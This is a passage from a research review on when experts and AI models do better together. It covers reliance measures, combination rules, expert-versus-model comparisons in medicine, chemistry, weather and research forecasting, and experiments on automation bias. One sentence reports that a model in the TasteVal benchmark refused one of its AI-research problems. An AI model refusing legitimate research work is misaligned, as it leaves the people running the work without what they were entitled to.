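Their own counts point to a different cause, under-reliance on the advice. In the four failures, people kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. The radiologists reading knee scans rejected correct advice 238 times and accepted wrong advice only 21 times, and the other three groups also rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

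Much of the trap follows from arithmetic. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the more accurate judge is right in most of their disagreements. A person who overrules a better model at random will therefore be wrong more often than right. To satisfy human correction, the person has to pick out the minority of disagreements in which the model is wrong, and the better the model, the smaller that minority. The radiologists were right in 44% of all their disagreements with the model and in 46% of those where they kept their own answer, so they could hardly tell when they were right and the model was wrong.

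Complementarity also does not require appropriate reliance in every respect. The clinicians rating ulcerative colitis rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. They still beat the model, because when they overruled it they were right 494 times and wrong 345 times. Their accuracy was also about 1.6 percentage points higher than when they worked unaided. Just over half of that gain came from changing answers on which they and the model had agreed, which corrected 52 answers and made 15 wrong. The rest came from switching to the model's answer, which was right 174 times and wrong 141 times.

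### What a fixed rule cannot guarantee

An observatory might try to avoid the problem by using a formula to combine the astronomer's probability with the classifier's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this can backfire even when both probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The following invented example uses the construction in their proof.

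| Candidates | Truth | Astronomer's probability of "real" | Classifier's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | flaw | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | real | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 12 | real | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | real | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 12 | real | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Both judges are calibrated. For instance, the astronomer gives a probability of 0.4 to five candidates, and two of them are real. If each judge answers "real" when their probability is above 0.5, each gets 29 of the 34 candidates right. Averaging their probabilities gets only 28 right, because it calls all six flaws real. Following whichever judge is more confident also gets 28 right.

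The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge, it is less accurate than the *worst* judge on some set of cases. The only exception is when a judge is certain. A calibrated astronomer who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is right, so a rule can safely let her overrule the classifier. A probability of 0.95 is not enough, because it may be badly wrong in the cases where the classifier disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes.

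Calibration describes each judge separately, but a rule needs information about how they behave together. In the example, past records of both probabilities and the truth would show that 0.4 from one judge and 0.8 from the other always means a flaw. A rule that used those records would get all 34 right. Methods that learn when to defer use such records. The theorem also doesn't apply to an astronomer who looks at the image again, because she can use facts about the case that neither probability reflects.

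The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often ordinary data resemble it. It also applies only to yes-or-no accuracy. If the observatory instead scores the probabilities by squared error, averaging them never does worse than the worse judge.

### Why different errors matter more than high accuracy

Suppose an astronomer classifies 80 of 100 candidates correctly and can work with either of two classifiers. Classifier A gets 90 right, but all ten of its mistakes are on candidates she also gets wrong. Classifier B gets 80 right, and all 20 of its mistakes are on candidates she gets right. Suppose she keeps every answer that she and the classifier agree on, and settles 80% of their disagreements correctly.

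| | Both right | Disagreements | Settled correctly | Team total | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With classifier A | 80 | 10 | 8 | 88 | 90 |
| With classifier B | 60 | 40 | 32 | 92 | 100 |

The expert can never do better with classifier A than A does alone, but when she works with the less accurate classifier B, the team beats her and both classifiers working individually. That advantage disappears if she settles disagreements badly. If she settles only 60% of them correctly, the team with B gets only 84.

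*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with 171 neuroscientists and three language models. They were given pairs of research abstracts, one genuine and one with altered results, and asked to pick the genuine one. The models were more accurate, but they found different items difficult. When a formula weighted each answer by its confidence, adding a human answer improved the result for every combination of models. When the formula ignored confidence, adding a human no longer gave a reliable gain. The models belonged to the now outdated Llama 2 family, and the researchers deliberately avoided the best available because a person can add little to a vastly superior model. The formula simplified an approach from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues,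 2022). It also learned its weights from items with known answers.

Adding a second model may help less than adding a person. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on detecting synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation in which images they got right was 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means being right and wrong on exactly the same images. Scientists may have less of this advantage over a second model, because they and their models often depend on the same literature, data sets and conventional assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns.

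People can become overconfident when they overlook how much information they share with a model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the model merely repeats what the doctor saw, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the repetition for independent confirmation will be far too confident, an error psychologists call *correlation neglect*.

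Amin and colleagues modeled mathematically when a machine's advice improves a person's estimate. In their model, the person and the machine each have some of the available clues, and the person wrongly treats the machine's estimate as independent of her own. The *overlap* is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The advice always improves her estimate if the overlap is below one half, but above that, advice from a weak machine makes it worse.

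A source's strength here is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose the person and what everybody knows beforehand each have precision 1. With an overlap of two-thirds, advice harms the person when the machine's precision is below 0.67. The pair is best between 0.67 and about 1.11, and the machine alone is best above that. With an overlap of 45%, the pair is best up to about 1.55. With an overlap above 75%, the pair is never best. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always gain from the advice, so the harm comes entirely from counting the shared information twice. Nobody has measured the overlap for a real scientific task, which limits the use of these thresholds.

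Better models may also leave people less to add. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* argues informally that as algorithms take in more of the information people use, their predictions become more accurate and more similar to human ones. People would then contribute mainly in unusual cases, where past data do not apply. This is compatible with Amin and colleagues' argument that the overlap stays roughly constant as machines improve. As a machine draws more clues from the same pool, half of its clues may always be ones the person also has, but it covers more and more of what she knows, so their errors become more alike.

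### When nobody knows how good the model is

A scientist can cheaply ask a language model to forecast the results of 500 experiments and compare its answers with her own, but finding out which forecasts are right is expensive because she has to run the experiments. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when she can be sure that using the model's forecasts will give better results than ignoring them.

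If a scientist knew how a model's forecasts related to the truth, she could use any new information in them to improve her own. Without that knowledge, she can still improve her forecast if the model's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors don't tend in the same direction as hers. She works out what forecast to expect from the model given her own. If the model's actual forecast is higher or lower than expected, she moves hers a small step in the same direction. If their errors do tend in the same direction, a safe step exists only when the shared error is below a limit, which is the model's minimum relationship with the truth multiplied by the share of the variation in her forecasts that is error. The more their errors have in common, the better the model or the worse the scientist must be for a safe step to exist.

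Byun and Wilder then measured the errors of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Its errors correlated with people's at 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and at 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Instructions meant to make the model think differently turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of task and instruction.

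That exception supports the argument about different errors. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments raised its own mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490 because the correlation had dropped to −0.34. Asking the model to correct likely human errors lowered its own error to 0.0230 but raised the combined error to 0.00520. The differences are small, and the human forecasts alone, after statistical adjustment, had an error of only 0.00524.

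### Effort, learning and missing answers

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity does not measure the size of the gain or the work it requires. Suppose astronomers review all 10,000 of a classifier's decisions from one night and raise accuracy from 90% to 91%. The pair is complementary, and the review prevents 100 errors. But at one minute per image, it takes about 167 hours, or 100 minutes for each error prevented. The observatory might find more explosions by spending that time on something else.

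The theory also mostly treats the person and the model as fixed. Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently good machine will eventually do better alone, but they assume that people never learn to use its advice better. Change can also make joint decisions worse. For example, an astronomer who has learned that the classifier fails on faint objects may keep overruling it there after an update has fixed the fault. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether complementarity lasts as people learn or the system is updated.

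Finally, assigning a case to one of the eight patterns requires knowing the right answer. In the colorectal study, a laboratory could determine it from a tissue sample. But a chemist who makes 20 of 500 candidate compounds can check her judgments and the model's only for those 20. For the 480 she rejected, she has a record of every disagreement but can't tell which judgment was correct.

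## Direct comparisons of experts and models on the same judgements

What an expert can add to a model depends partly on which is more accurate alone. Well before machine learning, psychologists began comparing the accuracy of experts with that of formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early evidence in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The studies he reviewed compared experts' judgements with predictions from a formula or a table of past frequencies for the same people. Both methods predicted outcomes that could be checked later, such as a student's grades, a prisoner's conduct on parole or a patient's recovery. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

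Larger reviews had similar results. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, which favours the formula if it is cheaper. More experienced experts did no better compared with the formulas. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental-health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in the most rigorous studies.

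One reason formulas can outperform experts is that they always give the same answer to the same facts. In *Man versus model of man* (1970), Goldberg took 29 clinicians' diagnoses from a personality test and fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Because it was based only on that clinician's answers, the gain came from applying the clinician's own policy consistently.

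Defenders of clinical judgement, including the psychologist Robert Holt, called these comparisons unfair because the experts often worked from a file without meeting the person, and sometimes had to predict things outside their normal work. But in one of Meehl's studies, university counsellors predicted first-year grades no better than a formula that used only school rank and one aptitude score, even though the counsellors had also interviewed the students and seen extra test results. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview. Missing information therefore can't explain the general result. However, most of these studies gave the experts a fixed set of facts, while in practice experts also choose which facts to gather.

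Meehl thought experts should overrule a formula only in the broken-leg case, which he considered rare, where the expert is nearly certain of a fact that all but settles the outcome. In *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find far too many exceptions.

All this evidence concerns human behaviour and health, where experts may wait years to learn whether they were right, or never find out. A chemist learns the yield of a reaction the same day, so these findings might not apply to laboratory work.

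### Diagnosis when the physician chooses the tests

In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, physicians and Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, started each case with a patient's initial complaint, then asked questions and ordered tests before naming a disease. In the hard cases, a second program held the full record and revealed a finding only on request. MAI-DxO has several AI agents discuss the case as a panel of doctors would.

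IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, solved 83.2% of 304 hard diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians solved 36.1%. On 325 more typical cases, all patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference works, and the tests they ordered would have cost two to three times as much as the system's.

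Holt's complaint partly applies here too. Hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out, but the study tested generalists working alone. The emergency cases are the fairer test, and the physicians still trailed by more than 33 percentage points on those. But every patient in that set was ill enough to be admitted, so the comparison doesn't test how well emergency doctors recognise people who can safely go home, which is also part of their job.

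The panel of agents explains little of the lead. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, with only a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases. UA.News reports that the panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400, but brought no significant gain on the emergency cases. The panel helped a weaker model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions on consenting patients at a Boston hospital.

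### Reaction conditions and neuroscience results

Chemists face a similar problem when they look for the reaction conditions that give the highest yield. Shields and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, measured the yield of one palladium-catalysed reaction under 1,728 combinations of ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration. They then turned the results into a game in which fifty chemists and engineers chose experiments in batches of five, seeing each batch's yields before choosing the next. An optimisation program played by the same rules. It fitted a statistical model to the yields so far and picked the most promising or informative experiments.

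The program started from random choices, and the chemists' first batch was better. By the third batch the program had overtaken them on average, and its results varied less from game to game. A laboratory that can run only five reactions would therefore do better with the chemist, and one that can run fifty would probably do better with the program, perhaps with the chemist choosing where it starts. Later programs handle much larger batches. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that chose plates of 96 reactions for a difficult nickel-catalysed coupling. It found conditions with a 76% yield, while chemists designing their own plates found none that worked.

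In neuroscience, language models beat experts at recognising real findings. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, reported that models picked the genuine abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the 171 neuroscientists described in the previous section. Including only the neuroscientists with the most expertise in each topic raised the human score to just 66%. Yáñez and colleagues still used the neuroscientists' answers to improve on those of weaker models.

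Choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting an experiment nobody has run, because an abstract's background and methods hint at the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested forecasting directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap around October 2030. No experts made the same forecasts, so it is not known whether models or experts predict these scores more accurately.

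### Unusual storms and doubtful findings

An average can hide the cases in which an expert most needs help. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared two models on 104 storms in the north-west Pacific from 2020 to 2024. One was Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model published in 2023, and the other was the European weather centre's conventional model, which solves the equations of atmospheric physics. Pangu-Weather started from the European centre's analysis of current conditions. The distances below are average errors in the storm's position, from the shortest forecasts to those five days ahead.

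| Track | Storms | Physics-based model | Pangu-Weather | Pangu-Weather's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 49–277 km | 50–245 km | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 30–354 km | 41–400 km | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 41–403 km | 53–241 km | 32.9% smaller |

Xu and colleagues attribute Pangu-Weather's failures to the scarcity of sudden turns in the training data. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation if seven storms are enough to judge by, because loops were even rarer and Pangu-Weather did best on them. Xu and colleagues also give a physical cause, a weak subtropical high (the pressure system that steers these storms). This is hard to follow, because most of the storms that Pangu-Weather predicted better than its rival occurred when the high was weak.

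The paper gives detailed results for human forecasters on only one storm, Khanun, which turned sharply twice within five days in 2023. Over forecasts of one to five days, the official American, Japanese and Chinese forecasts had larger average errors than Pangu-Weather, which had larger errors than the physics-based models. At five days, the errors of the forecasters and Pangu-Weather were indistinguishable. Official forecasters work with the output of physics-based models, so here they seem to have done worse than the models they were consulting. This may be partly because they often have to publish before the latest model run is ready. One storm isn't enough to rank forecasters against models, and Pangu-Weather now has successors. A later section covers weather services' operational use of such models.

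Some comparisons produce no winner. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) used prediction markets to forecast whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. Traders bought and sold contracts on each outcome, and the closing price served as the probability that the finding would replicate. Some markets had only software traders, trained on 402 earlier replications, and others mixed these with researchers from the field. In three fields, there were also markets with only researchers. The errors below are the average distance between the closing price and the outcome, which was 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it did not. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.50.

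| Field (five studies each) | Software alone | Software and researchers | Researchers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Marketing | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Political science | 0.48 | 0.39 | – |
| Education | 0.46 | 0.49 | – |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets mostly matched or beat the software, but the individual prices are less encouraging. The software's price lay between 0.61 and 0.76 for all 30 studies, so it predicted that every one would replicate. It was right about 17, the same score as answering "yes" every time, and the mixed markets were right about 16. In the 15 studies where researchers also traded alone, their closing prices predicted the result correctly nine times, compared with eight for the software and seven for the mixed markets. With so few studies,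 these differences are weak evidence that any method is more accurate than the others.

The markets ran in April 2023. The software, which was not a language model, used 41 features of each paper, such as its reported statistics and details of its authors. Chakravorti and colleagues cite later work in which groups of language models forecast as well as human crowds, or nearly as well, but they did not rerun their markets with such models.

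### Choosing experiments

TasteVal is the closest of these comparisons to everyday research, because participants had to decide what to try next over a long project. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. A human expert or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same for every participant, wrote the code and ran it on a single graphics processor. This design separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall.

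The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem. If the best expert needed 20 hours of processor time to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's *compute multiplier* was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match in about 17 hours what took the best expert 40. It refused one problem, but its multiplier on the other seven alone was almost the same.

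The scoring favoured the experts, because it compared the average of a model's six runs with the best of the experts' attempts. The experts were also paid to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. However, they could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, which many researchers now do. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, about 32 times as much as an Opus 5.5 run ($282).

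The compute multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 and showed no sign of accelerating. The time the models need to reach an expert's level is therefore falling much faster than their results are improving beyond that level.

The experts also kept an advantage in judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by repeating a run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake chance variation for progress.

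Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the models' final entries by originality, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. The experts' entries contained none either, so this result is not evidence that machines in particular lack originality. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to develop a new idea, or the problems may not need one.

### Tasks without an answer key

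Every comparison so far had an answer that the organisers could look up or measure. The hospital puzzles had a final diagnosis, the storms had a recorded track, and a program scored each TasteVal entry, usually within ten minutes. Comparisons need such answers, so they tend to leave out problems for which nobody has one. They also start after somebody has chosen the question, so TasteVal did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. A score on past cases can't guarantee the same accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

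Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their project's first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. A plausible cause of the gap is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check success, as in mathematics and programming.

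Other evaluators have found the same weakness. In a study of AI research skills, METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, asked models to design new tests of such systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*.

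These results support the existence of a gap, but showing that it is growing requires measurements over time. TasteVal provides one small measurement of this kind. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the problems to tell the models that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and gave them no feedback from it.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it | Share kept |
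|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Both models lost roughly half their efficiency or a little more, so the proportional drop was no larger for the newer model. Its absolute drop was larger, about 0.58 compared with 0.08 for the older model, because its efficiency was higher to begin with. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had seen the score when they set the standard, so the models' true disadvantage without it is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The rewritten problems still had a correct measure of success, even though it was withheld, whereas in much research people disagree about what the measure should be.

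Judging research proposals comes closer to that situation. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including some that lead on other benchmarks. This fits the idea of a growing gap better than TasteVal does, because the general progress that raised scores elsewhere barely shows up here. But each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, enough to hide a real improvement.

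The researchers' own judgement was also less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. They agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached the higher figure by letting them discuss disagreements, keeping only judgements they felt strongly about and dropping pairs with similar scores, so the benchmark covers the easier part of the task.

In political science, models have improved at a task that has no automatic score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing who or what had written each one. The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the leading models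 released since January 2026 beat him on design. The proposals have an advantage over published papers, though, because nobody has yet tried to collect the data they call for.

The same models mostly chose weaker questions than Snyder did, but the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether a question's quality is something a model could aim at. The value of a question may depend on what people in a field care about, or even on a person having asked it. Study design also has no answer key, but trained people largely agree on what makes a design convincing. The difficulty for models may therefore come less from the lack of an answer key than from experts' disagreement about what makes a question good. Where experts disagree that much, a laboratory can't decide who should choose its questions by comparing accuracy.

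## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Most of the comparisons in the previous section tested the expert and the model separately. To find out what people do with a model's answer, experimenters measure how well people perform alone, how well the model performs alone, and how well people perform with its advice, all on the same kind of case. They need both solo measurements to tell whether the advice helped people and whether people with advice did better than the model alone.

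Experiments can present the advice together with the case, or they can have participants answer first, then see the advice and decide whether to change their answer. Of 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used the two-step method. This method shows which answers the advice changed, but it also makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. An astronomer who receives candidates already scored does not judge them before seeing the machine's scores.

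### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measures are how often people agree with the advice and how often they switch to it. Neither shows whether they were right to do so, so researchers count responses to right and wrong advice separately. A common method treats every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, and every wrong final answer after right advice as under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that this method does not distinguish answers influenced by the advice from answers that happened to match it. For example, an astronomer who mistakes a satellite streak for a star, and then sees the classifier make the same mistake, counts as over-reliant even though the classifier did not change the astronomer's answer.

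A newer pair of measures avoids this by using only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows the machine scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

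By these measures, the two medical studies whose counts were given earlier differed mainly in how often doctors accepted right advice. Doctors reading spinal X-rays, who did better with a model than they or the model did alone, accepted right advice 81% of the time and resisted wrong advice 90% of the time. Radiologists reading knee scans, who did worse than their model, accepted right advice only 16% of the time and resisted wrong advice 91% of the time.

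### Combinations against the better party alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that included all three measurements and appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 results in all. Because the experiments used different units, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (typical spread) of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

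| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the model was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

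Advice usually helped people, but on average the person and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did better than either alone. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes much routine filling-in, which a person can leave to the machine.

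Whether people or the model performed better alone mattered more. One group of researchers tested several tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and models that were all 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, so the model alone would have done better. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the model, though they did not test this. The seven clinical data sets described earlier follow the same pattern.

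The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers happened to pick. Roughly seven results in which the model was better for every three in which people were better would produce it, and a different ratio could change its sign. The method is also slightly biased towards finding losses. When the model and the people are about equally good, the higher of their two scores is probably partly due to luck, and the combination has to beat that score.

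Most of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, and only three experiments divided the task between person and model in advance. Models have since overtaken experts at more tasks, which should put more decisions in the table's last row. But people may respond differently to an assistant they can question than to a label alone, and the pooled experiments provide little evidence about this difference.

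### Whether participants had a chance to learn

People who have just started using a machine-learning system cannot know where it fails. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most participants were in this position. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with such feedback.

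In those conditions the combination did slightly better than the human or the system alone, whichever was better (*g* = 0.12), and in the others slightly worse (−0.17), but both estimates are compatible with zero. The contrast was sharper when the system also explained its advice, with a gain of 0.30 when there was feedback and a loss of 0.31 when there was none. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only people who can check whether the system was right in each case.

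This is plausible, and it may account for Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations had no effect overall. But it is not proof of cause, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies that gave feedback may also have had easier tasks, keener participants or weaker models. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each characteristic recorded in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the result held, but this cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. The gain with explanations and feedback also comes from only 24 results in at most ten studies, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

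Feedback can fail, too. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to decide which of 60 fictitious patients should receive an experimental drug. Each patient carried a label, supposedly from an AI system, of high or low sensitivity to the drug. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

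They nevertheless treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. The higher rating is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, which would be the correct rating only if nobody recovered without the drug. A typical physician had left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without treatment. By following the label, the physicians collected too little of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong. An observatory has the same problem when it never inspects what its software discards. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice.

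Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in anonymous internet users. But the physicians saw no symptoms or medical history, so their training could not help them. The experiment tests how doctors learn from a series of outcomes. It does not show how well they would notice a label that did not fit the patient they were examining.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In all these experiments, people had to choose an answer. Scientists can often decline to answer, and doing so can be useful. For example, an astronomer who leaves a candidate unclassified has a reason to take another exposure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how machine advice affects their willingness to decline.

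Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that the model would get wrong, and its answers were almost always wrong. In the conditions with payment, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. In the last experiment, the model's advice appeared automatically.

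| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice automatic) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
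| 4 (advice automatic) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI's advice gave fewer correct answers than people without it, so the advice must have led some of them to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 30 out of 100 for people who had no AI advice and 76 for people who had it.

Payment made people consult the model a little less often and overrule it more, but it did not restore their use of "I don't know" as an answer. Based on the percentages in the paid part of the last experiment, people without AI lost about 4 cents over the six questions, while people with AI lost about 39 cents.

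Accepting the advice may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the advice was wrong. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and people who have usually had good answers from chatbots have some reason to expect another. Three stronger models answered most of the same questions correctly much of the time. The experiments do show that people didn't recognize an obscure visual detail as the sort of thing a language model might invent, and that a small fine for errors hardly made them warier. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" answers to the same degree when the advice is usually right. If they do, the harm would be much smaller.

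### Professionals who follow or miss too much

Automation bias can lead people to overlook what a system did not flag. In an experiment for *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers looked for problems in programs, sometimes starting from a language model's review. The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of this work. The developers judged most of the model's points valid, and they tended to concentrate on the places it had flagged instead of searching the rest of the code.

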